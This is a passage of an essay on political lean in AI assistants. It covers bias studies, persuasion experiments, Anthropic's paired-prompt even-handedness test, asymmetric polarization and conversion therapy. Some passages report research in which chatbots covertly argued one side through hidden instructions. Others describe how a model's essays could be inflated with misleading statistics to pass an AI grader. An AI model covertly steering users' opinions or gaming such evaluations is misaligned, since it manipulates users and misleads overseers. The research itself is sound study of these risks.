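The death penalty is a good test case because, according to Hall, people may agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. In an answer to the Stanford team, one model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolition would show that "human life is always valuable, even when someone has done something terrible," but did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also produced arguments against the death penalty, which most Americans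 have supported for decades. But the MIT researchers' reward models had a weak or even reversed lean on this issue.

On transgender rights, the Post found that Grok 4.3 gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public views, though overall it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. The Decoder infers that somebody deliberately changed Grok's output on certain topics. That is a guess, but researchers in Sweden also found Grok far from the other models on gender, migration and crime. If the guess is right, a company can reverse its assistant's position on one moral question while leaving most of the others unchanged.

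Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, looked for a lean in the moral values behind such positions. They asked seven models to rank the five concerns from moral foundations research: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All seven ranked care first and fairness second. Four put purity third, and Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek put it last. The title comes from an email that Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind moral foundations research, wrote after seeing the results.

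Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that a model's description of its own reasoning may be inaccurate, so a ranking is weak evidence of how the model answers real questions. A ranking also doesn't show how far the other three concerns fall behind care and fairness, and the size of that gap is where liberals and conservatives differ. Still, this ranking fits the conservative complaint about how assistants treat the sanctity of life.

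Neuman and colleagues also gave the models a dozen standard political scales. On the Pew Research Center's ten-item ideology index, which covers homosexuality, immigration and the size of government, ChatGPT chose the liberal response every time. On average across all the scales, ChatGPT and Perplexity leaned furthest left, while Gemini had no measurable lean.

They also compared models before and after fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior, and found that it generally increased the liberal lean. The lean may start in the training text that all developers share, but this comparison suggests that companies then add to it, probably without meaning to. Neuman and colleagues think human raters and safety rules reward answers that avoid harm and exclusion and discourage appeals to authority or purity. The LessWrong writer suggests that models may also learn to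 avoid ordinary conservative opinion because it appears online alongside much of the hateful text they are trained to avoid.

### Measuring a lean requires a center

Whether a model leans left depends on what its answers are compared with. Researchers have used at least three baselines: public opinion, the midpoint between the political parties, and the correct answer. The same response can get a different result under each.

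Suppose that 70 percent of a country supports same-sex marriage, and that one of its two main parties supports it and the other opposes it. An assistant that gives each side half of its answer is midway between the parties but to the right of the public, because the 30 percent who object get half the space. The answer also treats the objections too favorably if the case for same-sex marriage is clearly better, as Hand believes, and not favorably enough if the Catholic Church is right.

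If the assistant says that same-sex couples should be allowed to marry, it agrees with most of the public, but it also takes one party's side and moves well to the left of the midpoint. A conservative can cite the midpoint to show that this answer is biased, and a progressive can cite the polls to show that the balanced answer was, without either of them getting the numbers wrong.

The political midpoint also differs between countries. Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models write texts on 107 political issues before Sweden's 2026 election, using 77 writing tasks such as opinion pieces and social media posts. They then compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. According to the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT stood out for mostly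 neutral and balanced texts. Only Grok was far from the others.

OpenAI's models therefore look left-leaning in the United States and centrist in Sweden. Some of the difference must come from the tasks, since a long opinion piece has more room for both sides than a 30-word answer. But part probably comes from the countries' politics. The Post counted support for single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, as left-leaning, but in Sweden a comparable position would hardly distinguish left from right.

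The same kind of comparison gave a different result in Denmark. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested models from several developers with questionnaires that Danish newspapers and broadcasters use to match voters to candidates. Brandl places all the models at the center or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party, in *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release on the study.

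The Danish team also ran a test that came closer to having correct answers. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' questionnaire responses and asked the models which party each voter should choose. A voter with a Conservative candidate's opinions should presumably often be sent to the Conservatives, yet some models never recommended that party first. They also recommended Venstre, the main center-right party, too rarely. But the parties they recommended too often ranged from the far-left Red–Green Alliance to the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. A simple preference for the left would not produce that pattern, but limited information about Danish politics might, and Brandl notes that the models were trained mostly on English-language sources.

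The center also moves over time. The LessWrong writer argues that many Republicans have recently adopted positions that most conservatives used to reject, such as ending birthright citizenship. A model that kept giving the same answer would appear to move left as the party moved right. Whether a company should follow such a shift depends on its goal. If it wants supporters of both parties to trust its assistant, it has a reason to follow. If it is trying to report which moral arguments are good, a change in a party's platform is no reason to change the answer.

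The choice of baseline sometimes makes little difference. Neuman and colleagues measured each model's lean against its own estimate of the typical American's views, and write that measuring from the midpoint of each scale would give virtually the same results. They also object to calling every lean a bias, since a model that gives care more weight than authority may be applying a different moral principle without reasoning badly. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't address the conservative critics' objection to a company applying a contested principle on everyone's behalf.

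Researchers can avoid part of this problem on questions that a company itself classes as open. The specifications tell the assistant not to pick a side on these questions, so a reader can check whether it argued one side more fully or more sympathetically without first deciding where the center is. Anthropic's test with paired prompts works roughly this way. This method doesn't help decide which questions should be open.

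### Newer models and personal accounts

An October 2026 test of later models produced far more lopsided results, though it asked about candidates, not moral issues. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race, and told them not to hedge. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), GPT named a major-party candidate in 1,111 of its 1,437 replies, and 97 percent of those picks were Democrats. Grok named one in 1,038 replies, and 92 percent of those picks were Republicans. Most of the remaining replies were refusals.

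ChatGPT's and Grok's consumer apps refused to answer the same question. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test used the company's developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, which is not what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple tricks got the apps to make recommendations that largely matched the test results. His results suggest that a model can have a strong preference that users rarely see because the company has trained or instructed the model not to express it.

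Grok's results are hard to reconcile with its left-leaning answers in the Post's test, but the two tests used different versions and asked for different things. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that, of seven chatbots its researchers tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

ChatGPT's answers also depend on who is asking. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton researchers, reports on 160 users in five states who put election questions to their own accounts just before the November midterms. Each user asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point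 scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice were outright endorsements, and the shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

The effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary and uses two AI models as judges. If the result holds up, researchers who test models through the developer interface will miss some of the slant that users see. ChatGPT would also have fallen slightly short of the revised Model Spec, under which a model should not assume that a user wants a particular perspective. OpenAI had published that revision only two days before the audit began, so the version people were using may not have been trained on it.

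An assistant that leans left for everyone could shift public opinion in that direction, while one that shifts toward each user's party would leave average opinion unchanged and make people more confident in what they already thought.

### Slanted summaries of history

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant can change opinions when nobody has asked it to persuade. They had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. All the summaries were accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate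 and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

Readers' opinions, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), averaged 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, a small effect (d = 0.14). When the researchers had GPT-4o frame its summaries politically, the average was 3.67 with a liberal framing and 3.36 with a conservative one. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries therefore raised the average about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones.

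This is the most direct evidence that an accurate but slanted account can shift moral and political opinions, but it is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no detectable effect of the default summaries in any group, and a further analysis moderately favored there being none. The experiment covered two events and one model, and it measured opinions right after people read the text. The baseline is again a problem, because the comparison shows only that GPT-4o's accounts moved people to the left of where Wikipedia's did, and many conservatives think Wikipedia already leans left.

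One of the researchers, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, said that the modest effects "could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts. This buildup is the main concern about subtle influence, and a single-session study can't measure it.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came much closer to testing it. They built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in three states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified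 chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question may be zero.

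The covert arguments had little effect partly because participants rarely encountered them. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who received an argument moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument.

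Timing may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, while most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous day, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14. That comparison is less reliable than the main result because it depends on what participants chose to talk about, but it suggests some of the influence fades quickly.

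Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew over the weeks. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as those with few openings, but their views shifted no further. This counts against the idea that the effects of slight slants compound, though even the first group averaged fewer than two conversations containing covert arguments. Nobody has run a comparable experiment in which people consult a slanted assistant about moral questions for years.

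### When the user raises the subject

Basic income came up only in passing in the main experiment by Velez and colleagues. A smaller experiment they ran on the same platform is more informative about people who ask an assistant a moral question directly, such as whether abortion is wrong. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a more positive view of social media to some and a balanced appraisal to others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

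A slanted answer to a question the user is discussing can therefore modestly shift their views for at least a few weeks. Most people have weaker convictions about social media than about abortion, so the effect on views about abortion would probably be smaller. It might be larger for a moral question that someone is considering for the first time.

Such conversations make up a small share of what people do with assistants. About 0.04 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform, or one in 2,500, concerned abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At the platform's rate, an assistant that had a billion conversations a week would still discuss abortion in 400,000 of them.

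AI systems can be very persuasive when they try to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations and found the AI systems reliably more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that current models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive. But few people choose to argue at length with an AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use these models.

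### Fears of quiet influence

Conservatives worry that assistants are quietly moving the public to the left, while progressives worry that Musk, or a government with contracts to award, could use them to move it to the right. The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* reports that both Democrats and Republicans shifted toward the bias of the version they used when researchers gave them deliberately biased versions of ChatGPT. In the experiment on basic income, the open conversation moved both supporters and opponents of the policy.

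But the main result of Velez and colleagues should make both sides less afraid of an assistant that slips one-sided remarks into unrelated conversations. The covert group also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers. However, the researchers used only hidden instructions and kept them deliberately mild. Training could also give the model itself a slant, whether or not anyone intended it, and that slant would affect every moral question at once.

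The argument for reticence from scale included the assumption that a tenth of the people on each side would adopt their assistant's view. Given these results, a tenth is far too high for passing remarks but not absurd for an open argument, since one conversation moved support for basic income by 21 points. A plain verdict on euthanasia, given to someone who asked for it, would probably have an effect between the two, and its size would depend on how much argument came with it.

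Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions at regular intervals and watching for changes in the answers. The Princeton audit complicates this, because an outsider with a new account may not get the same answers as a longtime user. Anyone monitoring an assistant for slant would need volunteers from both parties to ask the questions from their own accounts.

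## Should balance be symmetric when the political sides are not?

Researchers who test an assistant by sending it matching requests from the left and the right assume that the two sides deserve matching treatment. Some critics of balance reject that assumption because they believe polarization is asymmetric, meaning that one side has moved further than the other from the center, or from accepted evidence or norms. They usually mean that Republicans have moved further. If they are right, an assistant that presents the two American parties as symmetrical describes both inaccurately.

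### Which party moved further

The best-known evidence comes from votes in Congress. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal devised a scale that runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Members who often vote together get similar scores, and members who serve for many years make it possible to compare scores across Congresses. Drew DeSilver of the Pew Research Center used these scores in *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2022). In the fifty years after 1971–72, the average House Republican moved from 0.25 to nearly 0.51, more than three times as far as the average House Democrat, who moved from about −0.31 to −0.38.

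The scores are a poor measure of positions on any single moral issue, because they compare members with one another on whatever bills come up. In 1996, 118 House Democrats voted for the Defense of Marriage Act, which barred the federal government from recognizing same-sex marriages. In 2022, every House Democrat voted for the law that repealed it. Over that period, the party nearly reversed its position on same-sex marriage while its average score hardly changed.

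Thomas Mann of the Brookings Institution and Norman Ornstein of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute warned journalists in a 2012 Washington Post article that "a balanced treatment of an unbalanced phenomenon distorts reality." Their book from the same year, *It's Even Worse Than It Looks*, called the Republican Party an "insurgent outlier" that scorned compromise and dismissed evidence. In 2011, for example, House Republicans had refused to raise the government's borrowing limit without spending cuts, which risked a default. A reporter who wrote that "both parties" were refusing to compromise would have hidden who was making the threat.

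Their argument is mostly about conduct, which a reporter can document. It is weaker as a general verdict on the parties, since conservatives can list norms that Democrats have broken, as when President Obama decided in 2012 to shield young immigrants from deportation after Congress had failed to pass a bill to do that. It also doesn't settle which party is right about abortion.

Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins think the parties differ in kind as well as in distance. In *Asymmetric Politics* (2016), they describe the Republicans as the vehicle of an ideological movement and the Democrats as a coalition of social groups that each want particular policies. Republican politicians therefore tend to argue from broad principles, such as limited government, and Democrats from specific programs. Many Americans agree with Republicans about the principles and with Democrats about the programs. An assistant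 that gives both sides equal space could still help Republicans by discussing principles, such as whether government should do less, or help Democrats by discussing programs, such as whether government should pay for insulin.

Surveys of voters complicate the claim that Republicans moved further. Pew's *The Partisan Divide on Political Values Grows Even Wider* (2017) gives the share of each party's supporters who agreed with these statements:

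| Statement | Democrats, 1994 and 2017 | Republicans, 1994 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants strengthen the country | 32%, 84% | 30%, 42% |
| Society should accept homosexuality | 54%, 83% | 38%, 54% |
| Racial discrimination is the main reason many Black people can't get ahead | 39%, 64% | 26%, 14% |

Democrats moved further on all three. On immigration and homosexuality, Republicans moved in the same direction but more slowly. Gallup found a similar pattern in how people describe themselves. Between 1994 and 2024, the share of Democrats who called themselves liberal rose by about 30 points, and the share of Republicans who called themselves conservative rose by about 19.

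Republicans have moved further than Democrats in Congress, but among voters, Democrats have moved further on several of the cultural questions that people bring to an assistant. A company that wrote rules to account for asymmetric polarization would have to choose between these measures, and each party would favor the one that shows the other moving further.

### Distance from the center and accuracy

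A side can be far from the political center and still be correct, as supporters of votes for women were in 1870, so distance from the center doesn't justify giving a view less of a hearing. Inaccuracy might justify it, and there is good evidence that one side in American politics currently shares more false or unreliable news than the other.

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter accounts from October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

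The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, so those numbers alone don't show that Twitter was politically biased. Because professional fact-checkers might be accused of leaning left, Mosleh and colleagues also had ordinary people rate the sites. The difference remained when the raters were politically balanced, and even when they were all Republicans. The researchers concluded that a platform with a politically neutral rule against misinformation should expect to suspend more conservatives. They did not show that Twitter suspended each account for sharing misinformation, and people who post campaign hashtags are not typical voters.

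Thomas Renault, Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found a similar gap in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*. Volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write notes correcting misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Volunteers flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The researchers found that Republicans did not outnumber Democrats on X by enough to explain this. The rating rule makes it hard for one side to push through a partisan note, but it protects less against volunteers who check one side's posts more than the other's.

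Both studies measure what people share, not their moral views. A man who posts a fake story about a politician may have thought carefully about euthanasia. The gap also doesn't hold for every subject. In a 2021 survey by the Skeptic Research Center, more than half of respondents who called themselves very liberal guessed that American police had killed a thousand or more unarmed Black men in 2019. Databases of police killings list a few dozen at most. An assistant that trusted claims about policing more when they came from liberals would have repeated a serious mistake.

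### Why the midpoint moves

Suppose an assistant aims for the middle between two political sides. If one side stands at 3 on a ten-point scale of opinion about some policy and the other stands at 7, the midpoint is 5. If the second side then moves to 9, the midpoint becomes 6, although nobody has produced a new argument or fact. An assistant that still answers 5 is now one point off the middle, toward the first side.

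Under this rule, each point a side moves shifts the assistant's answer by half a point in the same direction, so parties have a reason to take extreme positions. The other side could bring the midpoint back to 5 by moving from 3 to 1. The assistant would then give its original answer, even though the distance between the sides had doubled from 4 to 8.

A company could use the median person instead. If 45 people in a hundred stand at 3, ten at 5 and 45 at 7, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 when the last group moves to 9. Using the median protects the assistant from a party that radicalizes its existing supporters, but not from a campaign that wins over the ten people in the middle with a false story. It also makes the moral answer depend on how many people hold each view, which is the weakness of the social test for open questions.

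Most assistants set out two views and leave the verdict to the user instead of stating a midpoint, but their answers can still shift when a party changes its position. Suppose one party would allow abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb and the other would ban it after fifteen weeks. If the second party's leaders move to a ban from conception, a two-sided answer that follows them drops the fifteen-week limit, even though some voters still favor it. An assistant could include their view by describing the range of views people hold instead of the positions of two parties.

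In the 1850s some Southern politicians demanded that Congress reopen the Atlantic slave trade, which it had banned in 1808. The midpoint between them and the abolitionists would have been more favorable to slavery than the midpoint ten years earlier. But abolitionists who demanded immediate emancipation pulled the midpoint the other way, and they were right. So a shift in the midpoint is not evidence for or against either side's moral position.

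The middle is also a position that people hold and argue for. In the comments on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, one reader asked whether a model that scored in the exact center of a political test would be neutral or biased toward "neoliberal centrism." Another asked how the model had arrived at that score. A model that answers 5 to every question has the same average as one that answers 1 to half of them and 9 to the rest, but only the first gives centrist answers.

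### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that measures symmetry without having to decide where the political center is. The company had a political reason to want such a test. As Roytburg (2025) reported in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and the executive order on "woke AI" had been issued four months earlier.

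The test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 American political topics. Each pair contains the same kind of request from two opposing positions. For example, one prompt might request a persuasive essay in favor of a Democratic health policy and the other an essay in favor of a Republican one. The nine types of task include essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories that make a political point.

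Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original version, grades the answers. Anthropic's technical description, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explains that the grader reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It judges arguments on their evidence and how persuasively they are written, and explanations on their thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. A pair passes if the grader puts more than half of its probability on "similarly helpful," and the even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

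The grader also scores each answer on whether the model refused and how far the answer acknowledged opposing views. The scale for opposing views runs from 1, for a confident, unqualified argument, to 5, for one so hedged that a reader can hardly find the position. Answers that score 4 or 5 count as including opposing perspectives.

In 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, in 9 percent. The comparison wasn't quite equal because Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions that Claude receives in its consumer app, which ask for balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any standing instructions.

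The choice of grader also affects the scores. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, but some of that agreement is expected by chance because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic looked into why and found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer merely remarked that the issue was complex or one side got deeper arguments and better evidence.

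Newer models score close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3 percent without standing instructions, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The gain came from funny political stories and from requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on an automated news site, reports that Anthropic gave three later models 99 percent in October without stating the number of pairs or the grader. The site tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own, and outside AI judges passed 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from 82 to 100 percent.

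The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that scores 95 percent fails about 68 pairs, and its score is the same whether those failures favor left and right equally or all favor the left. A conservative who wants to know if Claude is biased against him therefore needs to see the failures as well as the score.

### When one side has the weaker case

The result of a paired-prompt test also depends on which positions are paired. If one prompt states a mainstream Democratic position and the other a fringe Republican one, a model passes by arguing equally well for both, and the test treats the fringe position as the counterpart of the mainstream one. The Washington Post's quiz had this problem when it coded military conquest as the right-leaning answer.

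Suppose the positions are well matched politically, but one has stronger evidence. The best honest essay for that side would rate 8 out of 10, and the best honest essay for the other would rate 5. If a model writes the best honest essay it can for each user, the grader should rate the first higher, so the pair fails.

A developer who wanted the pair to pass could weaken the first essay to a 5, which would be unfair to the user who asked for it. The developer could also have the model raise the second to an 8 with misleading statistics and confident prose. A careful grader would mark that essay down if it noticed the errors, but Anthropic doesn't score accuracy separately, and for persuasive essays the description mentions "reputable statistics" but not whether they support the conclusion. An honest model can narrow the gap with moral arguments that don't depend on the weak evidence, but it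 can't always close it.

Anthropic doesn't want either kind of cheating, and it says Claude should be factually accurate on any topic. A grader also has some room to call two essays similarly helpful when each gives its reader what the evidence allows. For a funny story or a moral argument about abortion, the evidence may not favor either side. But scores near 99 percent across 150 topics need explaining, because it would be surprising if the evidence were equally good for both sides on nearly all of them. We can't tell from the published scores whether Anthropic chose topics on which it is, the grader is lenient about differences in evidence, or the models are evening out the essays.

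A better test would compare each essay with the best case an able supporter of the same position could make. Supporters of each position could be the judges, in line with Anthropic's own goal that Claude describe each side's views as that side would. The essays that scored 8 and 5 would both pass, but an essay that scored 5 would fail if the best case for its side deserved an 8. Using supporters would cost more than using an AI grader, and they may overrate their own side's arguments, so the company would still need someone to check the facts.

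### The same rules with unequal results

Many defenders of even-handedness would accept unequal results if the rules are the same for everyone. Under such rules, an assistant would write an essay for either side on request, require the same evidence for a claim whichever side it helps, and correct every false statement it encounters. If Republicans share more false stories, it will correct Republicans more often. A company can check its rule by swapping the party labels and seeing whether the assistant answers the same claim, backed by the same evidence, the same way.

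This approach suits moral questions well because an assistant can state each side's reasons accurately without deciding which party is more extreme. The approach can also apply when a politician breaks a norm. An assistant that tells users a losing candidate should accept a result the courts have upheld can apply that standard to a Republican in 2020 and to any Democrat who later refuses to concede.

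A rule that treats everyone alike on paper can still be designed in a way that favors one side. A company might rigorously correct false claims about climate and vaccines but let false claims about policing or nuclear power pass. Each correction would be fair, but together they would suggest that only conservatives get things wrong. Relying on experts raises a similar difficulty. In *Polarized by Degrees* (2024), Grossmann and Hopkins describe how college graduates moved toward the Democrats while Republicans grew more hostile to universities and other institutions that employ experts. A rule of trusting those institutions will therefore look partisan to Republicans even where the institutions are right, and Republicans will have reason to object where the institutions present moral opinions as findings.

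### Different rules for different sides

Mann and Ornstein's argument can support a stronger conclusion, that the side with the worse record should get more scrutiny. If one party has repeatedly misled the public, a sensible listener stops giving it the benefit of the doubt, just as a bank looks harder at a borrower who has defaulted. Suppose 10 percent of one side's claims are false and 25 percent of the other's. Someone who can check only 100 claims will find about 25 errors by checking only the second side and about 10 by checking only the first. Equal scrutiny would leave more falsehoods in circulation than focusing on the second side, and the people who believed them would be worse off whatever their politics.

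Unequal scrutiny produces evidence that seems to justify it. If 10 percent of each side's claims are false, and a company checks 100 claims from one side and 300 from the other, it will find 10 errors on the first side and 30 on the second. Anyone who looks only at the totals will conclude that the second side makes false claims three times as often. The company can avoid that mistake by comparing error rates, but only if it keeps checking enough claims from the side it trusts more to estimate that side's rate.

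Unequal rules also penalize people for the behavior of others on their political side. A conservative nurse who asks a careful question about puberty blockers has done nothing to earn extra suspicion, and she will notice it. As with moral verdicts, a company whose owner distrusts Democrats could use the same rule against them.

An assistant has less need than a busy reader to judge a claim by the speaker's party, because it can usually examine the claim itself. The speaker's party is useful information when nothing better is available, such as when a politician describes a private meeting, but it is hardly useful on moral questions. There is no agreed record of which party's moral arguments have turned out to be correct, and a long list of false news stories can't replace one. The case for unequal rules is therefore strongest on disputed facts and fails on moral questions such as abortion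 or euthanasia. The case for equal rules holds for both kinds of question, provided somebody from each side helps choose which claims the assistant checks.

### More than two sides

An assistant that gives a French user only the left's and the right's views on politics leaves out much of the debate. After the 2024 elections, the National Assembly was split among a left-wing alliance, President Macron's centrists and the far-right National Rally, and none had a majority. Parties also don't always divide as an American would expect. In 2004, most conservatives and most Socialists supported a ban on conspicuous religious symbols in state schools, which the Assembly passed by 494 to 36, so it would be wrong to present the headscarf debate as left against right.

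Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, tested how assistants handle such disputes in 15 countries. They chose 30 sensitive topics, such as secularism in France and caste in India, and had local specialists write a short reference paragraph on each. In 2025 a separate group of experts put short, neutral questions to the free versions of eight chatbots in English and local languages. These experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality (avoiding partisan language), factual accuracy, balance (fairly including the relevant sides) and tone.

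The chatbots did better on neutrality than on balance. Average neutrality ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 by country, while balance ranged from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil, with France and India both at 3.50. An answer can evidently use calm, impartial language and still leave out some of the people involved. Dragomir and colleagues noted that the chatbots struggled to fit polarized multiparty politics into a short paragraph. On French extremism, several focused on the far right and said less about the far left, Islamist networks or state overreach.

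Sometimes the sides differ mainly in power, and phrases that sound fair to both mostly help the stronger one. In India, "bulldozer justice" means demolishing the homes of people accused of crimes, often Muslims, before any court has convicted them. The chatbots usually called it a contested law-and-order tactic, but not all of them named the officials who order the demolitions or the communities that lose their homes. On West Papua, where Indonesian forces have fought separatists for decades, the chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" without conveying how many allegations of abuse the security forces face.

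The scores come from experts' judgments on topics the researchers picked, and the companies have since replaced the models. The questions also asked for brief descriptions, so some omissions are due to brevity. Even so, the results seem to conflict with an early finding by OpenAI that the main axes of bias are consistent across regions, which OpenAI took as a sign that its American framework "generalizes globally." Both could be true, because an assistant may favor a side in the same ways everywhere, for instance by covering it more fully, while the number of sides and what divides them vary by country.

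A paired test can be extended to such countries, but this takes more work. Two positions on a topic need one comparison, three need three, and five need ten, so a test the size of Anthropic's would grow from 1,350 pairs to 13,500 in a country with five serious parties. Someone who knows the country would first have to identify the five positions.

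## A test case: conversion therapy

The argument over conversion therapy, the subject of GLAAD's tests of Llama 4, contains at least five questions:

- Does it change anyone's sexual orientation or gender identity?
- Does it harm people?
- Can an adult reasonably choose it?
- May parents choose it for a child?
- May the state forbid it?

Research can help answer whether conversion therapy works and whether it does harm. Whether an adult may choose it, or a parent may choose it for a child, is a moral question whose answer depends partly on that research. Whether a state may forbid it is both a moral and a legal question, and the US Supreme Court changed the legal answer in 2026.

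The 2019 Colorado law challenged at the Supreme Court in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) applies to "any practice or treatment" meant to change sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behavior or gender expression, or to reduce same-sex attraction. This definition covers both electric shocks and conversation. It arguably also covers a counselor who helps a gay teenager stay celibate because the teenager wants to, even if neither expects his attractions to change. It also groups sexual orientation with gender identity, although we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

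### The evidence on sexual orientation

In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed 83 studies published between 1960 and 2007. It concluded that efforts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm. Few of the studies were rigorous, and most of the rigorous ones dated from before 1981, when therapists still used methods such as electric shocks. Some participants became less aroused by sexual images of any kind, but they rarely became more attracted to the other sex.

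Supporters of the therapy long relied on Robert Spitzer's *Can Some Gay Men and Lesbians Change Their Sexual Orientation?* (2003). Spitzer, a prominent psychiatrist, had conducted telephone interviews with 200 people who said that therapy or prayer had changed them. In 2012 he apologized to gay people for the study and acknowledged that he had no way of knowing whether the accounts were true. An assistant that cited his results without his apology would create false balance.

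Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse, two psychologists at Christian universities, used a better design. They followed people in religious ministries for six to seven years instead of asking them to recall past changes. Of the 61 people they could classify at the end, 23 percent reported that their attractions had become mainly heterosexual, and 30 percent reported living chastely with less same-sex attraction. But 98 people had started the study, and if nobody who dropped out changed, the 23 percent figure falls to about 14 percent. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the ministries caused the changes people reported.

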